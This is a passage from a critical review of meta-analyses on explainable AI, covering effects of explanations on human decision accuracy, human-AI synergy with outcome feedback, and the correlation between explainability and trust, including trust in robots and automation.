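Without them, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15 (p = 0.06). It would be a mistake to conclude that the benefit disappears, since the drop from 0.09 to 0.07 is worth about a quarter of a percentage point. But the low-risk studies alone put the gain at 0.05, or about half a point, and Haag reasonably concludes that the true average is probably smaller than 0.09. (Tests for publication bias found no sign of it.)

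Risk-of-bias ratings may also miss problems that arise when a reviewer combines data. For an income-prediction experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), Haag took the AI-only group from the article's first study and the explained-AI group from its second. Even if both studies were well run, participants were not randomly assigned between those two groups.

### Do some types of explanation work better?

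| Type of explanation, against AI-only | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution or importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The three types of explanation do not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so the results do not support recommending feature attribution over the other two, even though only its effect is significant. Feature attribution is by far the most common type in these experiments, and its interval is less than half as wide as either of the others. Even if examples had the same effect of 0.11, an interval as wide as their current one would run from about −0.10 to 0.32, so the result would still be non-significant.

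The data do not show that the types are equally good either. The gap between feature attribution and counterfactuals is 0.13, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.4. Haag concludes that the type of explanation "does not systematically affect" performance, which is a stronger claim than a non-significant test supports. There is also reason not to read much into the ranking, because in the workshop version's smaller pool, counterfactuals had an effect of 0.17 and feature attribution only 0.06.

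The subgroup test also assumes that different people supply the data for each type, according to the Cochrane handbook, but several of these studies compared two or three types with the same AI-only group. In addition, the counterfactual category includes both the if-then rules from the experiments on reoffending, income and insulin and a loan experiment in which the AI showed predicted outcomes. A designer who wants to tell applicants what they would have to change cannot learn much from an average of these.

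Experiments that randomly assign people to different types of explanation avoid some of these difficulties, and Haag's appendix summarises several. Examples did better than feature attribution when people classified pictures of animals and objects, and they were also the most effective type in one of the mushroom experiments. But when moderators had to recognise hate speech in tweets about Asian people, highlighting the words that influenced the model helped more than counterfactuals, which sometimes caused distress. Wang and Yin's two experiments, on reoffending and forest cover, favoured feature importance. Perhaps examples suit pictures because people can see a resemblance at a glance, but these few experiments are not enough to establish that.

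### Cognitive fit as a possible reason

Haag uses cognitive fit theory to interpret the lack of a clear winner. Iris Vessey proposed the theory in 1991 in an analysis of research on graphs and tables. The theory holds that people solve a problem better when the form of the information matches what the task requires. They build a mental picture of the problem from the task and the display. When the two don't match, people have to translate one into the other, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely.

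On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether counterfactuals are better than feature weights in general. Counterfactuals might help someone exploring how a system behaves but only slow down someone who has to sort comments quickly. As support, Haag cites *Impact of explainable AI on cognitive load* (Herm, 2023), an experiment that measured the mental effort and performance of 271 prospective physicians. By Haag's account, participants used less effort and performed better on medical images when they were told why the model had reached its prediction than when they were told how the model worked or what would change its answer.

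The theory is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. A test would have required rating how well each explanation suited its task, without looking at the results, and then checking whether better matches had larger effects. Without such ratings, any outcome can be made to fit the theory, because one can always say afterwards that the explanations that helped were the ones that suited their tasks. Haag also could not test some obvious alternatives, such as the AI's accuracy or how much participants knew about AI, because most of the studies did not report these factors or hardly differed in them.

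One of those alternatives concerns what an explanation adds to what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments on text. In one, people tried to spot deceptive writing, and all three explanations tested improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations helped little. The reanalysis found that the explanations in the second experiment contained hardly any useful information beyond what participants' own decisions already reflected. Most people can recognise a favourable review without having words like "delicious" highlighted, but few know which words tend to signal a fake.

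Researchers can check this account before running the full experiment, which gives it a practical advantage over at least Haag's version of cognitive fit. They can have a small group do the task without explanations, see where its decisions go wrong, and choose explanations that supply what is missing. Two reanalysed experiments are not enough to establish that this is why effects vary across the 68 comparisons, but taking the same measurement for more of them could be.

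## Explanations in a meta-analysis of human-AI teams

Both meta-analyses of decision accuracy compared groups of people with one another, so they don't show whether a person with an AI's help does better than the AI alone. That matters to anyone who could let the AI decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments to find out. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Results with explanations did not differ significantly from results without them, and Vaccaro et al. suggested that researchers focus less on explanations.

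Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same experiments and were more hopeful. They argue that explanations help mainly when people also find out which answers were correct. Both conclusions about explanations rest largely on comparisons between different experiments, which are weaker evidence than randomised comparisons within a single experiment.

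### What synergy means

Synergy is the performance of a person with AI minus that of the better of the two working alone. Augmentation is the gain over the person alone:

synergy = person with AI − max(person alone, AI alone)

augmentation = person with AI − person alone

"AI alone" here means the model's own answers, with no person involved, unlike in the AI-only condition.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a 2023 project by Cabrera, Perer and Hong:

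| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review fake? | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Which bird is in this image? | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Both tasks used the same interface and source of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on each. On the hotel review task, people did much better with the AI than without it, but they would have scored higher by accepting every prediction. On the bird task, people working with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone.

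The AI got 27 of every hundred bird images wrong, so to reach 90%, participants must have answered at least 17 of those 27 correctly, and more if they also rejected some of the AI's correct answers. In every hundred reviews, they must have answered incorrectly on at least 4 of the 73 that the AI got right, even if they corrected none of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

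### 370 effects from 106 experiments

The team searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the selection criteria, which the team had registered in advance. The tasks range more widely than those in the two earlier meta-analyses and include predicting house prices and writing code. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

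Many experiments supplied several effects. Haag's model treated such effects as independent, but Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model, which allows for their resemblance:

effect = overall average + deviation of the experiment + deviation of this effect within its experiment + sampling error

The team also corrected the standard errors for control groups that several comparisons share.

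| | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 97.7% |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 93.8% |

If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average team would be about 2 points worse than its better member and about 6 points better than the person alone. The synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any single effect, experiment or paper, and was −0.22 when they grouped the effects by paper instead of by experiment. They also argue that publication bias would have made the estimate too high.

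The average is stable, but the true effects vary widely around it. In their re-analysis of these data, Berger and colleagues estimated τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, at about 1.1. If the true effects are normally distributed around the average of −0.23, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and 1.9, and about two in five are positive. The negative average therefore doesn't mean that people and AI generally make each other's work worse, and it is more useful to ask what distinguishes the teams that show synergy from those that don't.

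### Who was better alone

| Synergy | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The relative skill of the person and the AI made the biggest difference. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone. Augmentation and synergy are the same in this case, and averaged 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, but people still benefited from the AI's help, and by more than in the first case, with an average augmentation of 0.74.

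Averaging can explain part of this pattern, because someone who moves partway from their own answer towards a better adviser's will usually end up between the two. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it cannot be the whole explanation, because an average could never beat both the person and the AI. When people were better than the AI, they must have been selective about which of its answers they used.

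The other clear difference was that synergy was higher in tasks where people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, than in tasks where they chose from a fixed set of options (p = 0.006). The average for creation tasks was not significantly above zero, though, and rests on only 34 effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, which left little to divide between them. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to be informative.

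Keeping a person involved can be justified even when synergy is negative. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a rare mistake in radiology or bail decisions can have extremely serious consequences, so a person who prevents a few of them may be worth a small loss in average accuracy. For such uses, they also consider augmentation a suitable measure.

### Results with and without explanations

Nearly half of the 370 effects come from conditions in which the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy or augmentation between these effects and the rest. They also found no significant difference in either measure between conditions that showed the AI's confidence and those that did not.

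It is tempting to read this as a test of whether explanations work. But conditions with and without explanations often come from different experiments, and a small imbalance between those is enough to hide an effect of the size that is at stake here. Suppose that explanations really raise every effect by 0.10, but that the AI is the better partner in 75% of the cases with explanations and 65% of the cases without. Using the averages of −0.54 and 0.46 from above, the expected results are:

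with explanations: 0.75 × (−0.54) + 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.10 = −0.19

without explanations: 0.65 × (−0.54) + 0.35 × 0.46 = −0.19

The comparison no longer shows the benefit. A slightly larger imbalance would make explanations look harmful, and an imbalance in the other direction would double their apparent benefit. Random assignment within an experiment avoids this problem. The non-significant result here is therefore compatible with Haag's randomised estimate of 0.09 but adds little evidence to it.

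Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless write that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize this line of inquiry" and turn to relative skill, task type and the division of labour. This is reasonable advice about where large gains are likely. Even the randomised evidence suggests that a typical explanation adds very little accuracy, and the gap between −0.54 and 0.46 is about ten times as large. Testing another feature-attribution display on another online classification task will probably not teach researchers much.

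The advice goes too far if it means explanations do not matter. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other things, such as the type of AI, but say they had too few studies to check. The moderators they prefer, relative skill and task type, also come from comparisons between experiments, so these need randomised tests too. Designers also have reasons other than accuracy to explain a decision, such as letting a rejected applicant contest it.

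Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a successor meta-analysis that covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The two main averages barely changed: augmentation was 0.53, and synergy, which they could calculate for 171 effects, was −0.35. Unlike in the earlier meta-analysis, augmentation was significantly greater when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). They do not repeat the earlier advice about de-emphasising explanations.

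This is not good evidence that explanations work either. The comparison has the same weakness as the one from 2024. Its baseline is people alone, so any other advantage of the systems that gave explanations would be credited to the explanations. For example, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so explanations would look useful if researchers had tested them more often on other groups. The team also tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, which is why they call these analyses exploratory.

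For the update, language models searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. When a model from another company checked the extracted effects from 30 papers, it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring about the averages, but Vaccaro and colleagues still want larger independent checks, including checks of how the models coded features such as explanations.

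### The ten papers that gave feedback

Berger and colleagues think the 2024 meta-analysis missed a more important feature of the experiments, which is whether participants had a chance to learn. In the typical experiment, participants had one session with no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which of their answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

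Their proposed mechanism works as follows. Someone who sees the correct answer after each case can gradually work out how often the AI is right, how often they are right themselves, and on which kinds of case each does better. An explanation gives them more to learn from. A participant judging census records might notice that predictions based mainly on marriage keep turning out wrong, and start to overrule those while accepting the rest. Without feedback, the same participant sees the same reasons but cannot find out which of them go with mistakes. All they can judge is whether a reason sounds convincing. (Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments give people too little information to identify the correct answer at all.)

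To test this, they sorted the effects by whether people got feedback and explanations. Two of them read each paper independently to code the feedback. These are the estimates of synergy, with 95% credible intervals, which are the ranges that contain the true average with 95% probability if the model is right:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effects | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effects |
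| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 effects | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 effects |

Berger and colleagues express the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 21 means the data are 21 times as probable if there is a difference as if there is none. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 95% sure that there is a difference. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a factor below 1 favours no difference.

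Among conditions with explanations, there was strong evidence that synergy differed between those with and without feedback, with a Bayes factor of 21. Among conditions without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which is almost no evidence either way. For all conditions together it was 2.4, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 70%. There was also strong evidence that synergy was negative with explanations but no feedback (a Bayes factor of 17), and much weaker evidence that it was positive with both (a Bayes factor of 4).

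### How much of this is due to feedback?

None of the experiments in the pool randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the association could come from any other difference between the papers that gave feedback and those that did not. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the moderators from the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the effect never changed. This makes it less likely that any one of those moderators explains the association, but several together, or features that nobody coded, still could. The effect could also have shrunk considerably without changing direction.

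The estimate of 0.30 also depends partly on the data from the other group. The statistical model describes the two groups as a shared average plus and minus the same amount. In the output that Berger and colleagues published with the August 2026 version, the model's probability that this average is exactly zero was about 85%. Whenever it is zero, the two estimates must be equal in size and opposite in sign, which is why they came out at −0.31 and 0.30. The clearly negative result from 148 effects therefore helped to raise the other estimate. The 24 effects with feedback seem to be better than the 148 without, but the claim that they show positive synergy rests partly on the model's assumption about how the two groups are related.

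Those 24 effects come from very few papers. The supplement lists five that combined feedback with explanations. The exact composition is hard to reconstruct, because the supplement lists eleven papers with feedback where the article counts ten, and their effects add up to more than 98. In one of the five, the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, synergy was strongly negative despite the feedback. People with explanations scored about 11 points below the AI on the income cases and 9 points below it on reoffending.

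Another is the study by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law-school questions. In both papers, the researchers randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, so the results directly measure what explanations add when people have feedback. Neither paper found a clear benefit, though we would expect one if feedback made explanations useful.

The −0.31 for explanations without feedback means that people with explained AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, which is what usually happens when the AI is the stronger partner. It does not show that explanations did harm. Harm would show up as a negative added effect of explanation, and Haag's average for that effect is slightly positive.

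Berger and colleagues toned down their claims during revision. The first version, from December 2025, was titled *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, and its abstract said explanations were useful for synergy "only when" people could use feedback to check the AI's reliability. The August 2026 version, which *PNAS* published in September, describes learning as an "understudied but promising lever" and replaces "only when" with "mainly when". Its abstract also calls the overall difference tentative and adds that causal conclusions need experiments. These changes are improvements, but the published text still states that explanations "increase synergy", which a correlation cannot show.

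They also had data on individual cases for three studies, so they could track how people's behaviour changed. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when the task offered informative signals. This evidence is closer to the proposed mechanism than a comparison of averages, but it comes from only three studies. It also fits Berger and colleagues' condition that people learn from feedback only if it is accurate and arrives soon enough. A judge who releases a defendant may wait two years for the outcome, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

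### An experiment that randomised feedback and explanations

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of experiment missing from the pool. They ran it twice, once with 800 people from Mechanical Turk and once with 711 from Prolific, a similar platform. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the probability that each couple would want a second date. They judged 12 couples alone, the first two for practice. Then they saw the same couples again with predictions from a model with about 79% accuracy, and could revise their estimates.

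The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. Participants saw no explanation, a bar chart of what influenced the model's predictions in general (global), or a bar chart of what influenced its prediction for the specific couple (local). After each revised estimate, half of each group also learned whether the couple had actually matched.

Ahn and colleagues call their main measure behavioural trust, but it is a measure of reliance. It is the share of the distance to the AI's prediction that a person moved:

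weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's prediction − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5. Moving to 90% would give 1.25, which they call overshooting, and moving to 30% would give −0.25, which they call contradicting the AI. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the effects on this measure, in standard deviations:

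| Effect on reliance | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Global explanation | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Local explanation | 0.00 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

Feedback clearly increased reliance. Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations had no robust effect, since only one of the four intervals excludes zero, and that result did not hold when they calculated the measure differently. But all four intervals are centred above zero. Pooling the two experiments by inverse variance gives an effect of about 0.13 for each kind of explanation, with intervals that just exclude zero. So explanations probably did increase reliance in these experiments, about half as much as feedback did.

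Neither feedback nor explanations improved accuracy much. Feedback reduced errors significantly on Mechanical Turk but not on Prolific, and explanations had no significant effect in either experiment. There was also no sign that the two worked better together, on reliance or on accuracy. This last result bears most directly on the learning account, which predicts that explanations become more useful once people have feedback.

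Feedback also led people to overshoot the AI's prediction in 21% of cases instead of 8%, and to contradict it in 7% instead of 3%. Moderate overshooting could help, since errors kept falling until people had moved about twice the distance to the prediction, but contradicting the AI made estimates worse. People contradicted it partly because of bad experiences. Participants who had followed the AI and been misled relied on it less for the next couple of cases, and their errors grew. An AI that is right 79% of the time will sometimes mislead people, and one such case is very weak evidence about the next, so some of what people learned from the feedback was noise.

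The experiment is still a weak test of Berger and colleagues' proposal. Twelve couples give people little chance to learn which patterns in a bar chart go with wrong predictions, and an average over the last ten includes cases that people judged before they had learned anything. Ahn and colleagues also studied only one task, in which the AI was better than most participants. A stronger test would randomise feedback and explanations over a hundred or more cases and compare accuracy in the later cases, which Berger and colleagues consider the better measure of learning.

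## A meta-analysis correlating explainability with trust

Ahn and colleagues called their measure of reliance "behavioural trust", but trust usually means an attitude, which many designers hope to improve by adding explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found that trust tends to be slightly higher where explainability is higher, with an average correlation of about 0.2. This doesn't show that adding explanations will make people trust a system more, because correlations between two questionnaire answers can arise in several other ways, and experiments that vary the explanations give less consistent results.

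### What a correlation of 0.2 means

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 records, selected 90 studies, and averaged their correlations with a random-effects model:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Average correlation (r) | 0.196 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.174 to 0.218 |
| I² | 78% |
| τ² | 0.009 |

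Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two quantities have in common. Here 0.196² is 0.038, so explainability and trust share about 4% of their variance.

Four per cent is small, but the tendency would be visible in a large group. If explainability ratings and trust are both normally distributed, about 56% of people who rate a system's explainability above the median also report above-median trust, compared with 44% of those who rate it below. The correlation is far too weak to predict whether a particular person will trust a particular system.

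The correlation also varies between studies. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.011, which gives a prediction interval of

0.196 ± 1.99 × √(0.009 + 0.011²) = 0.01 to 0.39

The true correlation in a new, comparable study could therefore be anywhere from near zero to about twice the average, and explainability and trust could share between 0% and 15% of their variance. Only about 2% of true correlations would be negative, so the direction is much more predictable than it was for accuracy, which Haag's figures implied that explanations reduce in about a third of settings.

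### Inconsistencies in the paper

Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in the text. "Weak" is the better word, because the usual rule of thumb treats 0.1 as a small correlation and 0.3 as a medium one.

The other inconsistencies are more worrying. The text gives two different estimates of the average, with two different Z-values (the estimate divided by its standard error). An average of 0.196 with the published interval should have a Z of about 17, which is far too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the paper should still report its one main result consistently.

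Atf and Lewis also say that they excluded qualitative studies, yet they describe 30 of the 90 as measuring trust qualitatively. An interview study does not normally produce a correlation, so it is unclear what those 30 contributed. With the reported τ² and I², an interval as narrow as 0.174 to 0.218 requires roughly 90 equally precise correlations, and 60 would have given a wider one. Either the 30 studies did supply correlations and the description is wrong, or some of the other 60 supplied several each, in which case the interval is probably too narrow, as Haag's may be.

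The main figures are at least consistent with each other, and they are what one would expect from about 90 studies with around 400 participants each. With studies that large, I² can reach 78% even though the true correlations differ only modestly.

The meta-analysis supports a weak positive correlation between explainability and trust, probably near 0.2, that varies from study to study. The third decimal place of the estimate is not reliable. The abstract's conclusion that explainability contributes to building trust is also unsupported, because it draws a causal claim from correlations.

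### One experiment analysed both ways

*Explanation matters* (Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, 2023) tested the link between explainability and trust in two ways with the same participants and got opposite results. It randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, and compared the trust of the two groups. It also asked everyone how explainable the system seemed and how much they trusted it, and correlated the answers.

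Participants compared 20 pairs of signatures and decided whether the second of each pair was forged. The researchers first recruited staff at a large insurance company, who passed the invitation on. Everyone saw the verdict of an AI that was right in 16 of the 20 cases. The explained-AI group also saw the signature coloured by SHAP, with red for pixels that suggested a forgery and green for pixels that suggested a match. They could adjust the colouring with a slider. Afterwards, all participants filled in a questionnaire.

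The table gives the share of variance in each outcome that goes along with the group people were assigned to, and the share that goes along with how clear they found the AI's reasoning:

| Outcome | Assigned to see explanations | Rated the reasoning as clear |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (questionnaire) | 2% | 19% |
| Ease of use (questionnaire) | 0% | 14% |
| Trust (questionnaire) | 0% | 13% |
| Correct answers (measured) | 2% | 0% |
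| Time taken (measured) | 19% | 0% |

Seeing explanations made no detectable difference to trust (p = 0.77), but people who found the reasoning clear trusted the AI more. Perceived clarity and trust shared 13% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. A meta-analyst could therefore record either roughly zero or a value near the top of the prediction interval above, depending on which result they took from this experiment.

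Hamm and colleagues count the second result as support for their hypothesis that explainability increases trust. They also conclude that explanations make people find a system more useful and easier to use, although random assignment had no significant effect on either. The data support the narrower conclusion that people who rated the dashboard highly on one question also tended to rate it highly on others.

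The finding of no effect on trust is not strong evidence either. The analysis included only 79 people, so it could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The explanations also did little to make the AI seem more explainable. The groups did not differ significantly on a scale that combined four questions about this (p = 0.31), and Hamm and colleagues continued the analysis with the one question on which they did. They had also excluded 27 of the 67 people assigned to see explanations because those people had barely used the slider. They did not filter the other group this way, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable. People who used the slider more might be more curious about AI than average, or more doubtful about its answers.

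### How ratings can correlate without explanations doing anything

Surveys that measure only perceptions cannot separate the effect of an explanation from people's other reasons for rating it highly. Someone who already trusts a system may judge its explanations generously, or something else may raise ratings of both trust and explainability. In the signature experiment, how much people enjoyed using the dashboard accounted for 11% of the variance in how explainable they found it, while whether they had seen any explanations accounted for 9%.

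Accuracy could play the same role. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea, who each chose an AI system they had used and rated it. Perceived accuracy predicted trust more strongly (standardised coefficient 0.49) than the feeling of understanding the system did (0.39). Explainability was connected to trust through that feeling of understanding, and the product of the coefficients along this path is only 0.14 (0.35 × 0.39). Participants presumably tended to choose systems that had served them well, and may have rated everything about those systems favourably. Rehman describes the results as associations among perceptions, not causal effects.

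Using one questionnaire for both ratings adds a further problem, which researchers call common method variance. Some people tick high numbers whatever the question, some want to appear consistent, and some are simply in a good mood. If such habits account for a share *m* of the variance in each of two answers, then

observed correlation = m + (1 − m) × correlation between the rest of the two answers

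Two otherwise unrelated answers will still correlate at *m*. Estimates of *m* vary a lot. It averaged 11% in *When algorithms evaluate people*, a survey about AI video interviews, and was about 30% in *From Willingness to Practice*, a survey of primary school teachers. A share of 11% would account for more than half of a correlation of 0.196, and 30% would account for all of it.

This doesn't prove that the average found by Atf and Lewis is an artefact. These estimates come from surveys on other subjects, and the statistical method behind them can misclassify real agreement between opinions as a habit of answering. In the survey about video interviews, every predicted relationship remained significant after a correction. Careless or random answers also lower correlations, so the net distortion could be upward or downward. But answering habits can easily produce a correlation as small as 0.2.

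The signature experiment fits this account well, because the clarity rating predicted all three questionnaire outcomes but neither of the two outcomes that the computer recorded.

### Transparency and trust in the Atlas of Human-AI Interaction

A much larger collection of papers shows a similar contrast between surveys and experiments. Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, used a language model to extract 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers. Among claims that one thing affects another, the most common pairing was transparency and trust, with 121 claims from 116 papers. For 117 of these, the published breakdown gives the kind of evidence and the direction:

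| Kind of evidence | Trust increased | No effect | Trust decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation | 94 | 2 | 7 |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Claims of an increase make up 91% of the claims from uncontrolled observation, which includes most surveys, but only 57% of those from controlled experiments. These percentages are based on counts of extracted claims, not a pooled effect. A claim from a survey of thousands counts the same as one from a dozen students, and a paper can contribute several. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that how often a claim appears does not establish how strong the evidence is, and they have not yet had experts check the extraction. Transparency is also a broader idea than explanation.

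The table may show that the link weakens once researchers control for other influences, but differences in sample size alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose the true correlation is always 0.2, which for two equal groups means a Hedges' g of about 0.4. A survey as large as Rehman's would then find a significant increase about 96% of the time, and an experiment as small as the one with signatures only about 43% of the time. Fourteen claims are too few to tell whether the causal effect is weaker or is the same size but often missed by small experiments.

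One experiment in the Atlas compared four levels of transparency in a tool for exploring data. Transparency did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the tool. They still used more of its suggestions on the harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate. Even a sound estimate of the effect on trust would therefore not show how people use the advice.

### Evidence from experiments that varied the explanation

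Settling the matter would require a meta-analysis of experiments that randomly assigned people to see explanations or not and then measured their trust. No such meta-analysis seems to have appeared since 2025. Haag pooled only controlled comparisons, but they measured how well people did a task rather than how much they trusted the system.

The nearest equivalent is older and covers automation more generally. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) pooled 89 experiments. According to a summary in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, transparency increased trust and improved speed and error rates, but may also have led people to rely too much on the automation when it was wrong. This is some evidence that information about how a system works can raise trust, but it is not specific to explanations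 of machine-learning models.

Recent experiments mostly report increases as well:

- *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found higher trust with full explanations than with little or no explanation (p = 0.0006 for the difference between three versions).
- *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) measured the trust of 213 people in a system that recommends which settings to try next. Scores rose once the system gave explanations, whichever of three formats it used. With rules, for example, the average went from 56.4 to 59.9, or about 0.4 standard deviations.
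- *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that 128 people reported more trust when a language model's written explanation accompanied a chart than when they saw the chart alone.

In all three experiments, the same people rated the system with and without the added explanation. This makes small changes easier to detect, but participants can see what has changed and may guess which answer the researchers hope for. In the second experiment, the ratings without explanations came first, so people might also have come to like the system more through use. Their self-rated familiarity with such systems also rose. In the third, the chart was itself an explanation, so the result shows the benefit of adding a second explanation rather than of having one at all.

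*Can AI Help Explain AI?* also analyzes why trust rose. Of the total increase of 0.255 in the trust rating, 0.239 was associated with an increase in how well people felt they understood the AI. This result is consistent with explanations building trust by improving understanding, but the paper cautions that measuring understanding does not establish a causal mechanism. The study varied the explanations but did not separately vary understanding, and the same people rated both understanding and trust. Anyone who liked the new version better could have raised both ratings together.

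Not every experiment found that transparency increased trust. Berlin School of Economics' *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?* describes an experiment by Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner in which 200 people classified short texts as positive or negative and earned money for each correct answer. The researchers varied whether the AI highlighted the most relevant words and whether it showed its confidence, and their results went against the common assumption that transparency increases trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review that covers 20 papers on explainability, found mixed results. Explanations increased trust in several studies, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complicated images, but in others they made no difference to trust, slowed people down or required more mental effort. The review also lists a correlation between perceived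 explainability and trust alongside these experimental results, but a correlation cannot show what happens when a designer adds an explanation.

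## Transparency among the predictors of trust in robots, automation and AI

Explanations are one of many things that might make people trust a machine. Since 2011, several meta-analyses have compared influences on trust ranging from the machine's reliability to the user's age. People seem to trust machines more when the machines work well. But the 2011 meta-analysis that identified performance as the main influence included no effects of transparency, so it could not show that performance matters more than transparency, which is a common summary of this research.

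### Trust in robots and automation

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined research on trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. It sorted the possible influences into three groups: the person (such as age and attitudes towards robots), the robot, and the environment (such as culture and the type of task). *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to automation in general.

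The table shows the average effects on trust. Cohen's d is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.

| | Robots, group differences (d) | Robots, correlations (r) | Automation, group differences (g) | Automation, correlations (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| System | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Environment | 0.47 | 0.11 | too few effects | too few effects |
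| Number of studies | 11 | 10 | 30 | 16 |

Features of the robot had the largest effects in the first meta-analysis. In the second, features of the system still had much larger correlations with trust than features of the person, but the group differences were almost equal. Even the broad claim that the machine matters more than its user therefore depends on the kind of data. The estimate of −0.02 for the person is also unreliable. It averages two studies with effects of 0.01 and −0.88, so the first must have received about 97% of the weight.

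Hancock and colleagues further divided the robot's features into performance (such as reliability and predictability) and attributes (such as personality and human likeness). Performance had a d of 0.71 and an r of 0.34, compared with 0.47 and 0.03 for attributes. They concluded that performance had the strongest association with trust.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, a longer report for the US Army on the same analysis, lists every effect, and none is labeled "transparency" or "explanation". The list also shows that there was little evidence about performance.

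The 0.71 comes from two studies. In a 2008 dissertation by Ross, people trusted more reliable systems more in eight of nine comparisons. In an experiment by Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010), people tended to trust slow robots more than fast ones. Hancock and colleagues counted this as an effect of performance, although a slow robot does not necessarily do its job better. Only Ross's dissertation studied reliability, and its title refers to "multiple decision aids", which the selection criteria excluded.

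The correlation of 0.34 comes from five studies with widely varying results. Averaging the listed correlations within each study gives values from −0.44 to 0.86. The two highest come from research on detecting deception (0.62) and on pilots' opinions of cockpit automation (0.86), neither of which is an obvious case of trust in a robot. The other three studies each average 0.20 or less. Ross's nine correlations for reliability average about zero, even though the same dissertation supplied the large group differences.

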